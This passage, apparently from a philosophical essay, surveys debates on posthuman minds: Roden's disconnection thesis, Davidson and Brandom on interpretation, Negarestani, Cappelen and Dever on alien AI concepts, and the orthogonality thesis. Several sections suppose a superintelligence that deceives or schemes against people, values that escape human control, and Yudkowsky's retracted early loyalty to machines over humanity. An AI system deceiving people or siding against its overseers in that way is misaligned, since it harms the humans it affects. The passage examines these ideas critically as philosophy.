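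Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, had already tried to define posthumans without an essence in *Humanity's End* (2010). He used the biologist Ernst Mayr's idea that a species is a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. On this view, posthumans would appear when radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between enhanced people and everyone else. (Agar also gives species a role in his account of value.)

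Roden objects that Agar's reproductive criterion suits the evolutionary past better than a technological future. If laboratories routinely moved genes between species, barriers to sexual reproduction would do much less to keep populations apart. The criterion also does not apply to AI systems or uploads, which do not reproduce sexually. It can go wrong even for ordinary people. For example, doctors might give some children an extra pair of chromosomes that protects them from disease but leaves them able, as adults, to have children only with each other. They might still work with, joke with and marry people who lack the extra chromosomes. Agar's test would class them as posthuman, whereas Roden's would sensibly leave them in the Wide Human.

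### Knowable only by letting it happen

Roden thinks disconnections would probably be *diachronically emergent*, meaning they would result from a process that takes time. Nobody could infer them from the starting point of the process, so people could find out what happened only by letting it run.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970, is a simple illustration. Each square of an unlimited grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares, the R-pentomino, spreads and throws off fragments for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The rules are simple, but people had to run the pattern to discover this. After that, they knew what it would do the next time. Roden similarly argues that after the first disconnection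 of a given type, people could use what they had observed to predict others like it.

Roden argues that the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working model. Until people do so, he says, they have no reliable grounds for thinking that the technology could lead to a disconnection, and once they have, a disconnection may be about to begin. But evidence can be reliable without being certain. The Manhattan Project never ran a full test of the type of uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, because its physicists were already confident that it would work. People might have similarly good evidence about a dangerous technology before anyone had finished building it.

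Roden's abstract argues that simulating the process may not be a safe way to let it run, because a simulation capable of predicting a disconnection would be so powerful that it could itself set off a singularity. Roden repeated the point years later in *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, a mix of theory and fiction, which says that a real predictor would be apt to produce the same differences as the thing it was predicting. This is plausible for AI, since a perfect simulation of an artificial mind would be hard to tell apart from the mind itself.

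Roden's argument is less plausible if people need only a rough forecast. Nobody has to run a pattern in the Game of Life to know that it cannot spread by more than one square per step. Nielsen's physical limits and Bostrom's expanding sphere are forecasts of this kind. The argument works only if the morally important features are among the unpredictable ones. Roden infers this directly from emergence, but a process can be unpredictable in most details and still have an important feature that people can foresee.

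### Whether any posthuman would be uninterpretable

Roden thinks people can know little about posthumans beforehand, but he disagrees with Vinge that they would be unknowable. He argues that no posthuman would be uninterpretable in principle. He calls a being that humans could never interpret under any conditions a *radical alien*. If such a being existed, he says, the inability to understand it would be a necessary part of the human cognitive essence. Roden denies that there are such essences. He concludes that there is no definite set of things that humans cannot interpret, and no reason to think posthumans would belong to one.

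Roden accepts that posthuman thought might be so powerful, or so strangely organized, that people without similar alterations could not follow it, but whether this happened would depend on how the disconnection went. In the 2010 paper, he imagines people who think together in a shared virtual reality of continuously varying images. Even the smallest variation in an image would change its meaning, whereas a slightly crooked written "a" is still an "a", so the thoughts might be very hard to translate into sentences. People who thought only in this way might lose the ability to hold beliefs of the ordinary kind, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru, and could drift out of human society. But others might keep both ways of thinking and act as interpreters. Roden suggests that "Posthuman Studies" could then become a real field of research.

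The argument against radical aliens fails because people can be unable to do something without having an essence that prevents it. No unaltered person will finish a book that takes five hundred years to read, whether or not mortality is part of a human essence. The limit on working memory that Halford and colleagues measured is similar. If it puts some ideas out of people's reach, it would also put them out of reach for any other creature that had it.

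Roden is right only if "in principle" allows for changing the person, which he acknowledges in the abstract. He argues there that people can connect their minds to new cognitive technologies, so the only necessary limits on human thought are those the laws of nature place on any such technology. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human nature permanently prevents people from understanding a singularity. But Vinge's claim was only about people who stay as they are, so he and Roden hardly disagree.

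People who stayed as they were would have to rely on the interpreters, as a defendant who does not speak the language of the court does. They could compare the answers of several interpreters, but if learning to understand posthumans had altered all the interpreters in the same way, their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

Roden's later work is in tension with the claim that nothing is uninterpretable in principle. *Disconnection at the Limit* describes a *hyperplastic* agent, one that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. Roden assumes for the sake of argument that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer one from the other. A hyperplastic agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after its next change. The ideas of belief and desire would be useless to it, and Roden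 concludes that people, who rely on those ideas to understand each other, could not interpret it. He admits that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit that may not be reachable in a world like ours. He uses the example mainly to question assumptions about agency, including the view of philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom that it requires shared practices of interpretation or reasoning.

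The inference is doubtful even if its assumption is granted. Anesthetists can reliably predict that a patient will lose consciousness, although nobody can deduce consciousness from the chemistry of the drug. They learned by observing earlier patients, and a hyperplastic agent could learn from its earlier changes. Also, a concept may still apply to a creature that has no use for it. Dogs presumably never think about desires as such, but their owners can easily see that they want to go out.

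### From the impasse to making posthumans

Roden responds to the impasse by giving up the attempt to judge posthumans beforehand. People have an interest in evaluating them, but if disconnections are emergent, they can do so only after one has occurred. He concludes that people have an interest in making this evaluation possible, by helping to create posthumans or by becoming posthuman themselves if that would make posthumans easier to understand. In the abstract he prefers the second course, because people who became posthuman could help to shape posthuman life instead of watching it. He calls the result "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

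On Roden's own account, people ought to evaluate posthumans in order to bring about good outcomes and avoid bad ones. If they created posthumans to find out whether it was a good idea, they would have their answer too late to use it. Similarly, a hiker who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous only because she is deciding whether to eat it would be foolish to find out by eating it. People may also be curious about posthumans for their own sake, as biologists are about life on other planets, but curiosity is a weak reason for taking a risk of this size.

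Some outcomes would not even satisfy the interest in evaluation. Roden lists the rapid extinction of all humans as a possible result of a disconnection, and that would leave no humans to do the evaluating.

Becoming posthuman raises a different problem, because the change may alter the person judging it. If a drug made everyone who took it glad to have taken it, their approval would be almost no evidence that taking it was a good idea. Roden came to accept a similar point, writing in 2018 that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting their own deliberation, since the change could alter who has a say and what standards they use. He also conceded that his thesis supplies no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. Without such criteria, people following the original plan, which was to wait for a disconnection and then evaluate it, would not know when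 to start evaluating.

### Precaution and the cane toad

Roden anticipates an objection from the precautionary principle. All versions of the principle put a heavier burden of proof on those who favor a potentially very harmful activity than on those who oppose it. If disconnections are emergent, nobody can show in advance that one will not go very wrong, so under the principle it would be wrong to try to bring one about, even to evaluate it.

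In reply, Roden distinguishes two versions of the principle. The stricter one would forbid any technology whose long-term effects are at all uncertain. This would rule out nearly every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up, since people depend on their machines and abandoning them could also be disastrous. The more reasonable version would require precautions only when there was some evidence of possible harm. But Roden argues that this evidence would appear only when a disconnection was already close. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen that George Boole's and Gottlob Frege's work on logic would help make computer programming possible, and Roden thinks people now are no better at foreseeing the long-term effects of research. He concludes that even a cautious society must put itself where it can recognize the danger, and that seeking to create or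 become posthumans is therefore compatible with reasonable precaution.

Raus thinks Roden is right that people will probably identify dangerous technologies too late. They may not notice they are crossing a bridge, as he puts it, until they look back from the other side. He regards stopping all technological progress as unrealistic and probably undesirable. The book's optimistic ending still somewhat surprised him, given the worries that precede it. Roden writes there that an apparent moral danger could turn out to be "an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being".

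Roden is right that the strictest version of the principle is hopeless, but his reply to the reasonable version is too weak. The history of logic shows that nobody could have identified Boole's work as dangerous in 1854, but not that people building a self-sufficient robot factory would be equally unable to see the danger. If the evidence appears only when a disconnection is close, caution may justify going far enough to see it. But people could then stop, so Roden's argument supports approaching a disconnection without supporting going through with one.

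In the abstract, Roden also rejected precaution because it makes sense only if people know what the worst case is. But people do not need a complete list of possible disasters to know that extinction would be one. Searle similarly complains that the book offers no clear guidance on regulating such risks. He also reads Roden as holding that, without a human essence, people are free to create whatever posthumans they like. Searle compares this to a parent who refuses to use the lessons of a difficult youth in raising a child. He thinks people have learned at least that sentient creatures suffer far more than they need to, and that people should not create posthumans who would suffer as much as humans do. They can apply that lesson without knowing what posthumans would think about.

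The most serious weakness in Roden's argument is that a disconnection may be irreversible, in which case evaluating it afterwards would not allow us to undo it. The introduction of cane toads to Australia illustrates the problem. In 1935 Australian sugar researchers imported about a hundred toads from Hawaii and released their offspring to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads had little effect on the beetles, poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them, and spread across the north of the country. Biologists have since evaluated the introduction thoroughly, and almost everyone agrees that it was a mistake, but many millions of toads remain.

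Suppose a disconnection has a probability p of turning out well, with a benefit G, and would otherwise do harm L if it continued. If people could reverse a bad disconnection after suffering a smaller harm c, the expected value of trying one would be

pG − (1 − p)c.

If they could not reverse it, the expected value would be

pG − (1 − p)L.

Being able to reverse the trial is therefore worth (1 − p)(L − c). With p = 0.9, G = 1, c = 1 and L = 20, the reversible trial is worth 0.8 and the irreversible one −1.1, although both have the same chance of success. Roden would say that nobody knows these numbers, but whatever they are, learning that a disconnection was bad helps people limit the damage only if they can still act.

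People would also have lost the easiest way to intervene. They can stop a machine that depends on them by cutting off its power or refusing to repair it, but a disconnected being can, by definition, function and reproduce without them. This doesn't make reversal impossible, since people have removed feral goats from a number of islands. But many posthumans, unlike goats, would presumably plan ahead, which would make them harder to remove.

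Roden's best answer would be that disconnections need not be sudden. He says that they could happen slowly compared with a human lifetime, and that some might remain partial. The people in the shared virtual reality might disconnect over several generations, during which many of them could still talk to their neighbors and would still depend on the same farms and hospitals. Others could then see how the group's lives were going, and either side could change course. This would let people learn about posthumans before it was too late, but only if the changes were slow enough to judge and people could undo them.

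## Whether every reasoning agent must share norms with us

Roden allows posthumans to be about as strange as technology can make them. Several philosophers think there is a limit, because a being that nobody could interpret or reason with would not have a mind. This is a claim about what thinking is, not a prediction about which machines people will build. If it is true, Vinge's wholly incomprehensible superhumans are impossible in the same way as chess without rules.

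### Davidson's interpreter

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the view that people organize experience with different schemes of concepts, so that someone with another scheme might have beliefs and hopes with no counterpart in ours. He proposed to test the view by translation. If two people can translate each other's languages, they share a scheme, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours at all.

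An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language, with no dictionary, can find out which sentences he accepts as true, and when. But he accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she knows neither. Friends who share a language meet the same problem on a small scale. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. You can work this out only because you assume he is right about nearly everything else, including that a boat is sailing by.

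The interpreter of an unknown language has to assume even more. Suppose the speaker says "glorp" whenever it starts to rain. She will guess that he means it is raining, which assumes that he can tell when it is. If she allowed that he might be wrong about almost everything, "glorp" could just as well mean that the sun is out, or something unrelated to the weather, and no further observation would help her choose. Davidson calls this assumption *charity* and holds that interpreters cannot do without it. If we want to understand others, he writes, "we must count them right in most matters".

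Anyone the interpreter understands will therefore agree with her about most things. If she finds no such agreement, she has no grounds for saying that the creature has beliefs, even very strange ones. Davidson infers that nobody could ever have good grounds for thinking that another creature's concepts or beliefs were wholly unlike her own.

Deciphering an ancient script depends on assuming that its writers shared some of our norms of reasoning. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, which the Minoans of Crete used more than 3,400 years ago, but they are fairly sure that one word on the clay accounts means "total", because the number after it is usually the sum of the numbers before it. They could only work this out by assuming that the Minoans could add competently.

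A defender of alien schemes might say that a system of sentences is a language if the sentences are largely true, whether or not we can translate them. Davidson replies that we have no grasp of truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white,

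and the right-hand side translates the sentence on the left. But a first-year student can reasonably believe that a lecture on quantum field theory was largely true, even if she could not put one sentence of it into words she understands. Davidson could answer that she might learn to, but then his argument depends on how much people can learn, which is what Vinge and Hanson disagreed about.

*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of notes on a Georgetown University website, suggests that Davidson confuses whether a community speaks a language with whether people have reason to believe it does. One can be true without the other. Bees were using their dance to direct each other to food before Karl von Frisch decoded it in the 1940s, though people had little reason to think so.

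Davidson considers how people might learn of a language they could not translate. Suppose they can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He answers that if a Saturnian claimed to be translating Plutonian, people would have to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnian. His answer is relevant to Roden's hope that some posthumans would interpret for everyone else. But it seems too skeptical. If Saturnians regularly came back from talks with Plutonians knowing how to cure another disease, people would have good evidence that the Plutonians had told them something, even if nobody on Earth could follow the conversation.

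Davidson also claimed less than his argument may suggest. He warned against announcing the "glorious news" that all speakers share a common scheme, since if nobody can make sense of schemes being different, nobody can make sense of their being the same either. He also allowed that translation can fail in places, as long as there is enough agreement elsewhere to make the failure intelligible. A posthuman might agree with people about rocks, rain and arithmetic and still be impossible to translate on many other subjects, perhaps including most of what it cared about.

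### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains claims by what a speaker must be able to do to make one. A trainer could teach a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but Brandom thinks the parrot would not be making a claim, because it doesn't understand what follows from something being red. A person who says the same words commits herself to the thing being colored and not green. If someone challenges her, she must give a reason, and if she can, others may repeat the claim on her authority. Speakers keep track of what everyone is committed and entitled to say, as players keep score in a game.

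In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) describes this approach as normative, pragmatist and inferentialist. It is normative because it concerns what speakers ought to say, given what they have already said. It is pragmatist because it begins with what people do when they talk, and inferentialist because it defines a claim's meaning by what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out.

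If Brandom is right, any posthuman that thinks must follow some norms that people would recognize. Suppose it accepts that all comets contain ice and that the object ahead is a comet. It must then accept that the object contains ice, or give up one of the first two claims. If it saw nothing wrong with accepting both and denying the conclusion, it would not be making claims at all, so this would not be an alien kind of logic.

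### Negarestani against Roden

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani applies Brandom's account to artificial minds in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He had earlier followed Nick Land, a British philosopher who expected capitalism to produce a machine intelligence beyond human comprehension. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) reads *Intelligence and Spirit* as a long argument against Land, although it never mentions him.

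Negarestani imagines building a general intelligence to find out what any such intelligence would need. *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019) describes the education of this machine, called Kanzi after a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols. Kanzi begins with simple causal responses to its surroundings, then learns a language, and eventually thinks about an objective world. Negarestani concludes that a mind needs a community and a public language in which its members can hold each other to norms. He also argues, according to *The philosophical disability of reason*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, that engineers could in principle reproduce everything in human thought by computation.

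Negarestani does not expect artificial minds to stay humanlike. He thinks many features of human experience are accidents, and that a mind can discover this and change them. At the book's launch, he and its editor, Mackay, discussed his distinction between *mind*, which gives structure to the world, and *intelligence*, which decides what to do with the mind and can revise its faculties. Such a being might differ enormously from present-day people, but it would have reasons for each change, and others could question those reasons. *Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* quotes his 2025 definition of rationality as a set of practices that make revisions face resistance, such as counterarguments and failed attempts to repeat a result.

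In his second chapter, as Le reports, Negarestani criticizes Roden's disconnection thesis along with popular ideas about superintelligence. He calls "unbounded posthuman intelligence" a myth. He says people believe in it because they count any information processing as intelligence, and so never explain what would make such a thing intelligent. Without further conditions, a rock could have a mind. He also objects that stories about superintelligence describe its most impressive abilities without explaining what they require. A machine that revises its values, improves itself, negotiates or plots must know something about itself, and he thinks such knowledge requires the concepts that a shared language provides. He considers it a kind of theology to describe posthumans only as radically different from us.

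The point about plotting works well against the idea of a superintelligence that is both a brilliant schemer and wholly alien. To deceive people by reasoning about them, a machine has to know what they believe and what they would accept as evidence. It would then understand human reasoning, and people could understand at least that part of its own. But deception doesn't always involve reasoning. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest gets enough food by calling like a whole brood of warblers, presumably without any view about what its foster parents believe. Natural selection produced that trick, and training might produce far more elaborate ones in machines.

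The objection has to take another form against Roden, because he never said that posthumans must scheme. He requires only functional autonomy, which even a computer worm has to a small degree. Negarestani can fairly ask why anything with that ability should count as an agent. But something that failed his test for intelligence could still dismantle a planet, and the danger to the inhabitants wouldn't depend on whether it counted as having a mind.

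Negarestani says that people recognize intelligent behavior anywhere by its likeness to their own reasoning, and he himself asks whether they are therefore only projecting their own image onto the universe. He thinks researchers on artificial general intelligence have neglected this question. Roden answers that philosophers such as Brandom are indeed projecting in this way.

### Unbounded posthumanism

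In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden distinguishes two kinds of posthumanism by how much they require of an agent. *Bounded posthumanism* is the more demanding. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann, for example, holds that a true agent is a person, who can answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. On his view, posthumans would be social beings, and probably speakers, however odd their bodies. *Unbounded posthumanism* sets no such limits a priori, that is, by argument alone, before anyone has met a posthuman. Roden defends it by trying to show that the arguments for ruling out wholly alien agents fail, which does not require him to show that such agents exist.

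In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* and later work, he challenges Brandom to explain what makes some behavior a practice that people can perform correctly or incorrectly. Regular behavior is not enough. Suppose some villagers have rung a bell on every market day for years, until a market falls on a day of mourning and nobody rings it. They may have broken their rule or followed one that always had an exception for days of mourning, and their past behavior fits both rules equally well.

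Roden thinks the most plausible view is that a practice has norms if a competent interpreter would judge that it does. But this theory explains the minds of a practice's participants by their place in it, and doesn't explain the interpreter's own mind. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden makes the same complaint about norm-based accounts of mind in general, which he says depend on an idealized interpreter. If these accounts need one thinker whose mind shared practice doesn't explain, he sees no reason to assume that shared practice explains all other minds.

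*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post responding to Roden, suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel can meet the objection. There, Brandom compares the users of a concept to judges in a common-law system. Each judge decides what earlier rulings require, and later judges decide whether she got it right, so every interpreter belongs to the practice. This reply is promising, though it explains how judges maintain norms better than it explains how the first norms arose. Even if Roden's objection succeeds, it shows only that Brandom's theory is incomplete, not that any agent exists outside every practice.

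Roden's other main argument is about experience. Edmund Husserl and later phenomenologists hoped that by reflecting carefully on their own experience they could discover structures that any experience of a world must have, such as the flow of time. Roden replies that some experience is *dark*, meaning that having it gives a person little or no understanding of it. It can affect what she feels and does without making her better at describing it. For example, someone may easily tell apart two very similar shades of blue side by side, but be unable to say how they differ or to pick one out the next day. The experience of time may be partly dark too. Time seems to flow continuously, but to find out whether it does, people would have to attend to ever shorter moments, which they cannot do.

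If people cannot fully describe the structure of their own experience, they can hardly prove that every mind must share it. Kasper Raus, in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares this view with Thomas Nagel's claim that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. But dark phenomenology removes only one reason for expecting posthumans to resemble us, and gives no reason to expect they won't. It also has little force against Davidson and Brandom, who do not rely on introspection. A person who cannot describe a shade of blue can still give reasons for thinking her car needs a new battery.

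### Losing track of what an agent is

By 2018 Roden had come to think that even requiring an agent to maintain itself might be too strict. An animal maintains itself partly by keeping its temperature steady, but he saw no reason why every posthuman should have a fixed boundary or a steady state. A hyperplastic being, which could change any part of its own structure, might keep nothing constant except the ability to change.

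Roden presents the result as a dilemma. If there can be agents that nobody could recognize as agents, the word "agent" applies to things that meet none of the tests people have for using it, which seems absurd. But if an agent must be something people can recognize as one, agents are just whatever our practices lead us to call agents, and he thinks human habits are a poor guide to a future without humans. He refuses to set limits on what counts as an agent, and accepts that the concept then becomes "maximally indeterminate" and that even the line between the Wide Human and the posthuman disappears.

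Giving up any idea of what an agent is weakens his position more than he suggests. He can no longer rule out a discarded phone as posthuman, and he cannot say what people ought to assess, or what they would be creating if they took his advice and created posthumans. Unbounded posthumanism may be impossible to refute in this form, but it no longer includes any definite claim about the future.

### Strange minds that people could come to know

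People can have criteria for consciousness without those criteria being fixed. In "Conscious exotica", a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, compared possible minds by how humanlike they are and by their capacity for consciousness. He wanted to allow for beings that were highly conscious and very unlike us, but he drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to reject the idea of a consciousness that no possible observation could reveal. People learn to use words such as "pain" and "aware" by interacting with one another, and Shanahan thought they could extend these words to exotic beings only by interacting with those beings too, perhaps after long study.

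He later took a similar approach to language models. In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object. A person who said this would normally have chosen one, but the chatbot need not have. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. (A model that makes private notes before answering could settle on an object there, so this fits the chatbots of 2023 better than later systems.) The chatbot keeps its answers consistent, as Brandom's norms require, yet it would be wrong to ask which object it had in mind. Shanahan and his colleagues proposed saying that it plays the part of someone who has thought of an object. This lets people use familiar words about an unfamiliar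 thing without assuming everything those words usually imply.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether AI systems might mean things that people have no words for. In one of their examples, a system searches medical, weather, crime and traffic records and finds why average lifespans have fallen in a community. The cause involves some of the hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, and it fits no existing category such as disease or violence. They give two reasons why Davidson's method might fail here. An interpreter may see that the system is sorting things intelligently but have no concept that sorts them the same way. Or the method may not apply at all, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires, and the system may have neither.

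They suggest two ways around the difficulty. One is *bridging*, in which people find an idea of their own that is close to what the system means or covers part of it, as a description in words covers part of what a painting shows. The other is *integration*, in which they learn to use the alien concept themselves. Someone told only that "gloobish" means "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes" knows as little as before. To acquire the concept, she would have to stand in the relation to it that gives the system's own outputs their meaning, and nobody yet knows what that relation is.

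Cappelen and Dever also discuss how to tell alien meaning from no meaning. Suppose Alex insists that his pet rock is saying it is snowing, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. He hasn't shown that the crystals do anything that meaning does. Cappelen and Dever compare this case with recessions. A society without money or banks could still have a recession, since a collapse in barter would slow its economy, but everyone needing a haircut could not be a recession. People can therefore recognize very unfamiliar examples of a thing if they know what role it plays. Looking for that role is a better way to deal with agency than Roden's, because it lets people revise their criteria without giving them up.

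Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks that a concept with odd boundaries is not very alien, since it still works like an ordinary adjective, whereas a truly alien language would lack names and predicates, or would have sentences that were neither true nor false. He believes such languages are possible, chiefly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing, and he suggests that AI systems might invent one, since they learn language without a faculty specific to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, an output can look like an ordinary English sentence without being a claim that anyone could ask the model to give reasons for.

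### Agreement about reasons and disagreement about aims

If Davidson and Brandom are right, every posthuman with a mind shares many beliefs and norms of inference with us. People could then ask posthumans what they were doing and why, point out contradictions in their answers, and bargain with them. People would be in a much better position than a goldfish is with us, although an explanation might still take longer than a human lifetime to follow.

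It would not follow that posthumans wanted anything that people want. Brandom's examples of practical reasoning show how much the norms leave open. One person reasons that only an umbrella will keep her dry, so she will open her umbrella. Another reasons that he is a bank employee going to work, so he will wear a necktie. A third reasons that repeating some gossip would harm someone to no purpose, so she will keep quiet. Brandom treats all three as good inferences for people with the relevant commitments. A posthuman could understand the third inference without making it, just as someone who has never worked in a bank can understand the reasoning about the necktie.

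Davidson later argued that an interpreter needs some agreement about values as well, because she cannot make sense of a speaker whose preferences all seem pointless to her. That is plausible, but the agreement may be limited. A burglar and a homeowner both value the silver, which is why they are in conflict. Neither Davidson's account of interpretation nor Brandom's account of assertion settles whether reason itself requires anyone to care about others.

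Cappelen and Dever point out that people could not give a machine Isaac Asimov's rule against harming humans if the machine had no concept related to harm. Machines therefore need to share some meanings with us to follow human instructions, but that is far from enough, since a torturer understands very well what harm is.

A community of reasoners can also exclude others who reason well. Slave owners in ancient Athens gave their slaves complicated instructions, understood their replies, and trusted some of them to run banks. They shared a language and many beliefs with these people but still kept them enslaved. Posthumans might likewise argue carefully among themselves about what to do with humanity without giving humans a say.

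## Whether posthuman values would have any claim on us

Even if every human understood what posthumans wanted, people would still have to decide whether to care. A man whose neighbor collects beer mats may bring her one from a trip because he likes her, though he thinks beer mats are worthless. If she convinced him that they were beautiful, he would have a reason to collect them himself. Similarly, people might help posthumans keep Jupiter's moons in a certain pattern as a favor, or because they came to think the pattern was worth having.

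Someone could do posthumans a favor without sharing any of their values. The favor only requires that their welfare matters, which most people would grant for any being that can suffer. It is harder to say whether what posthumans value could be worth valuing for humans too. The answer depends on where values come from. They might come from a truth that holds for every mind, from whatever desires a mind happens to have, from the kind of creature it is, or from what it would want if it knew more.

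### Moral truth that greater minds would see

Perhaps moral truths hold for everyone, as the truths of arithmetic do, and better reasoners discover more of them. The history of moral argument gives this view some support. For centuries learned people defended slavery, and their opponents prevailed partly by exposing the flaws in those defenses. If better reasoning has corrected moral mistakes before, people are probably still making some, and a mind that reasoned far better might find them. Humans would then have the same reason to listen to posthumans about justice as to listen to a great mathematician about prime numbers. Posthuman values would matter to humans as evidence of moral truths that already bind everyone, not because posthumans held them.

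Yudkowsky took this view to its extreme in his 1998 comment on Vinge, which he wrote as a teenager. He warned that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He would weigh the interests of both, but "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He admitted that he could not work out what the ultimate good was, so he adopted greater intelligence as an interim goal, reasoning that posthumans would be better at working it out, more likely to let it influence them, and better able to bring it about. He also thought that programmers should give an AI only goals that logic could support, not arbitrary ones. But he acknowledged that if morality was arbitrary and depended on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong".

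Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument behind this view and explained what was wrong with it. His younger self had allowed that life might have no meaning, but thought he could ignore the possibility. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and V(a) the value of an action a if it does. If life has no meaning, every action has the same value, which he set at zero. The expected value of the action is then

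p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which one is best. He concluded that people should act as if life had a meaning. Since they had failed to discover it in 2,500 years of philosophy, he thought they should build a superintelligence to discover it for them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that things matter a great deal and a superintelligence is completely indifferent to them. Building one could then be a catastrophe, and nothing in the formula cancels that out. Yudkowsky traced his mistake to how he had thought about the word "should". He had imagined it as a kind of pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right".

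*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he came to see this. He had been thinking about human intelligence, natural selection, and an imaginary physical effect in a science-fiction story he was writing. All three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes, though only human intelligence involves thought about right and wrong. He realized that a powerful enough optimizer would steer toward whatever outcomes its utility function ranked highest, and that a programmer could give it any function. He then saw that his old design would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, and would have wiped out humanity along the way.

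Yudkowsky's reasons count against the claim that greater minds would follow moral truth, but they do not show that there is no such truth or that greater minds would not know it. A historian may know exactly what a religion requires of its followers without feeling any pull to obey, and a superintelligence might likewise know what is right without being moved to do it. People could then learn little about morality by watching what posthumans did, and would have to ask them and decide whether to believe the answer.

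Other writers have found a binding purpose in the universe itself. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu argues that peace, prosperity and happiness are not ends in themselves, and that humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" who will carry evolution further. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) asks where this obligation could come from. He cannot find it in human laws, moral systems or widespread desires, and he doubts that it is coherent to speak of a requirement that holds regardless of what anyone wants. This is a good reply to Chu, who offers little to readers not already inspired by his vision. It is less convincing against ordinary moral claims. Most people think a stranger's agony gives a passerby a reason to help, even if he only wants to get home, and they see nothing mysterious in this unless they are asked to explain it.

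### Goals that do not follow from intelligence

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a tendency to rebel against given goals and choose worthier ones would be at most a fact about human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. In 2012 he called the general idea, that intelligence does not fix a being's final goals, the *orthogonality thesis*. He allowed for some exceptions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and only a fairly capable mind might be able to hold a very complicated set of goals.

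The main argument for the thesis is that skill at finding means to an end seems equally useful whatever the end is. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that superintelligence could emerge from programs that people wrote to make paperclips, fight wars, play the stock market or comfort the lonely, and it would be odd if all of these came to want the same things. The essay also points out that, on a popular view of rationality, an agent should resist changes to its desires, because otherwise its future self would stop pursuing its present goals.

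Chalmers argued in 2010 that the values of machines after a singularity may depend on how values are related to rationality. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Hume was right, more intelligence would not give a machine better values, so its makers would have to give it good ones. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might also be a "morality explosion". Later machines might then reject their predecessors' values as irrational, which would make their values harder for people to control, though the new values might be better. Chalmers leaned toward Hume's view but was not certain.

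Kant's view is less reassuring than it seems. Chalmers noted that Kant may have meant a special kind of reason that already includes morality, and a machine could excel at physics and engineering without it. The essay from Oxford University Press similarly argues that even if all rational agents with conscious goals and plans would converge on the same values, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being that sort of agent.

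The orthogonality thesis is about what posthumans might want, so it does not settle whether their wants would give humans reasons. The conclusion that their wants would not do so requires a further premise, often associated with Hume, that people have reason to do only what serves their own desires. The pattern of Jupiter's moons would then matter only to humans who cared about the pattern or about the posthumans who wanted it.

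But the premise also applies between humans. A man who sees a stranger's house on fire and feels nothing would have no reason to call the fire department, unless he feared being blamed. Defenders of the premise can reply that the rest of us still have good reason to condemn him, because we care about people in burning houses. This reply is fairly reassuring as long as most of those who can help are sympathetic humans, but it would be much less so if they were posthumans.

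### Value that depends on the kind of creature

Agar, whose definition of a species Roden disputed, offers a different answer in *Humanity's End* (2010). He defends *species-relativism*, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. He does not extend this to cultures, and he rejects the idea that moral judgments are true only relative to a culture. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he applies the view by asking people to judge enhancements by human standards, not simply by how much they increase a capacity. A woman who could run like a cheetah, for example, would be much faster, but running a marathon might no longer mean anything to her.

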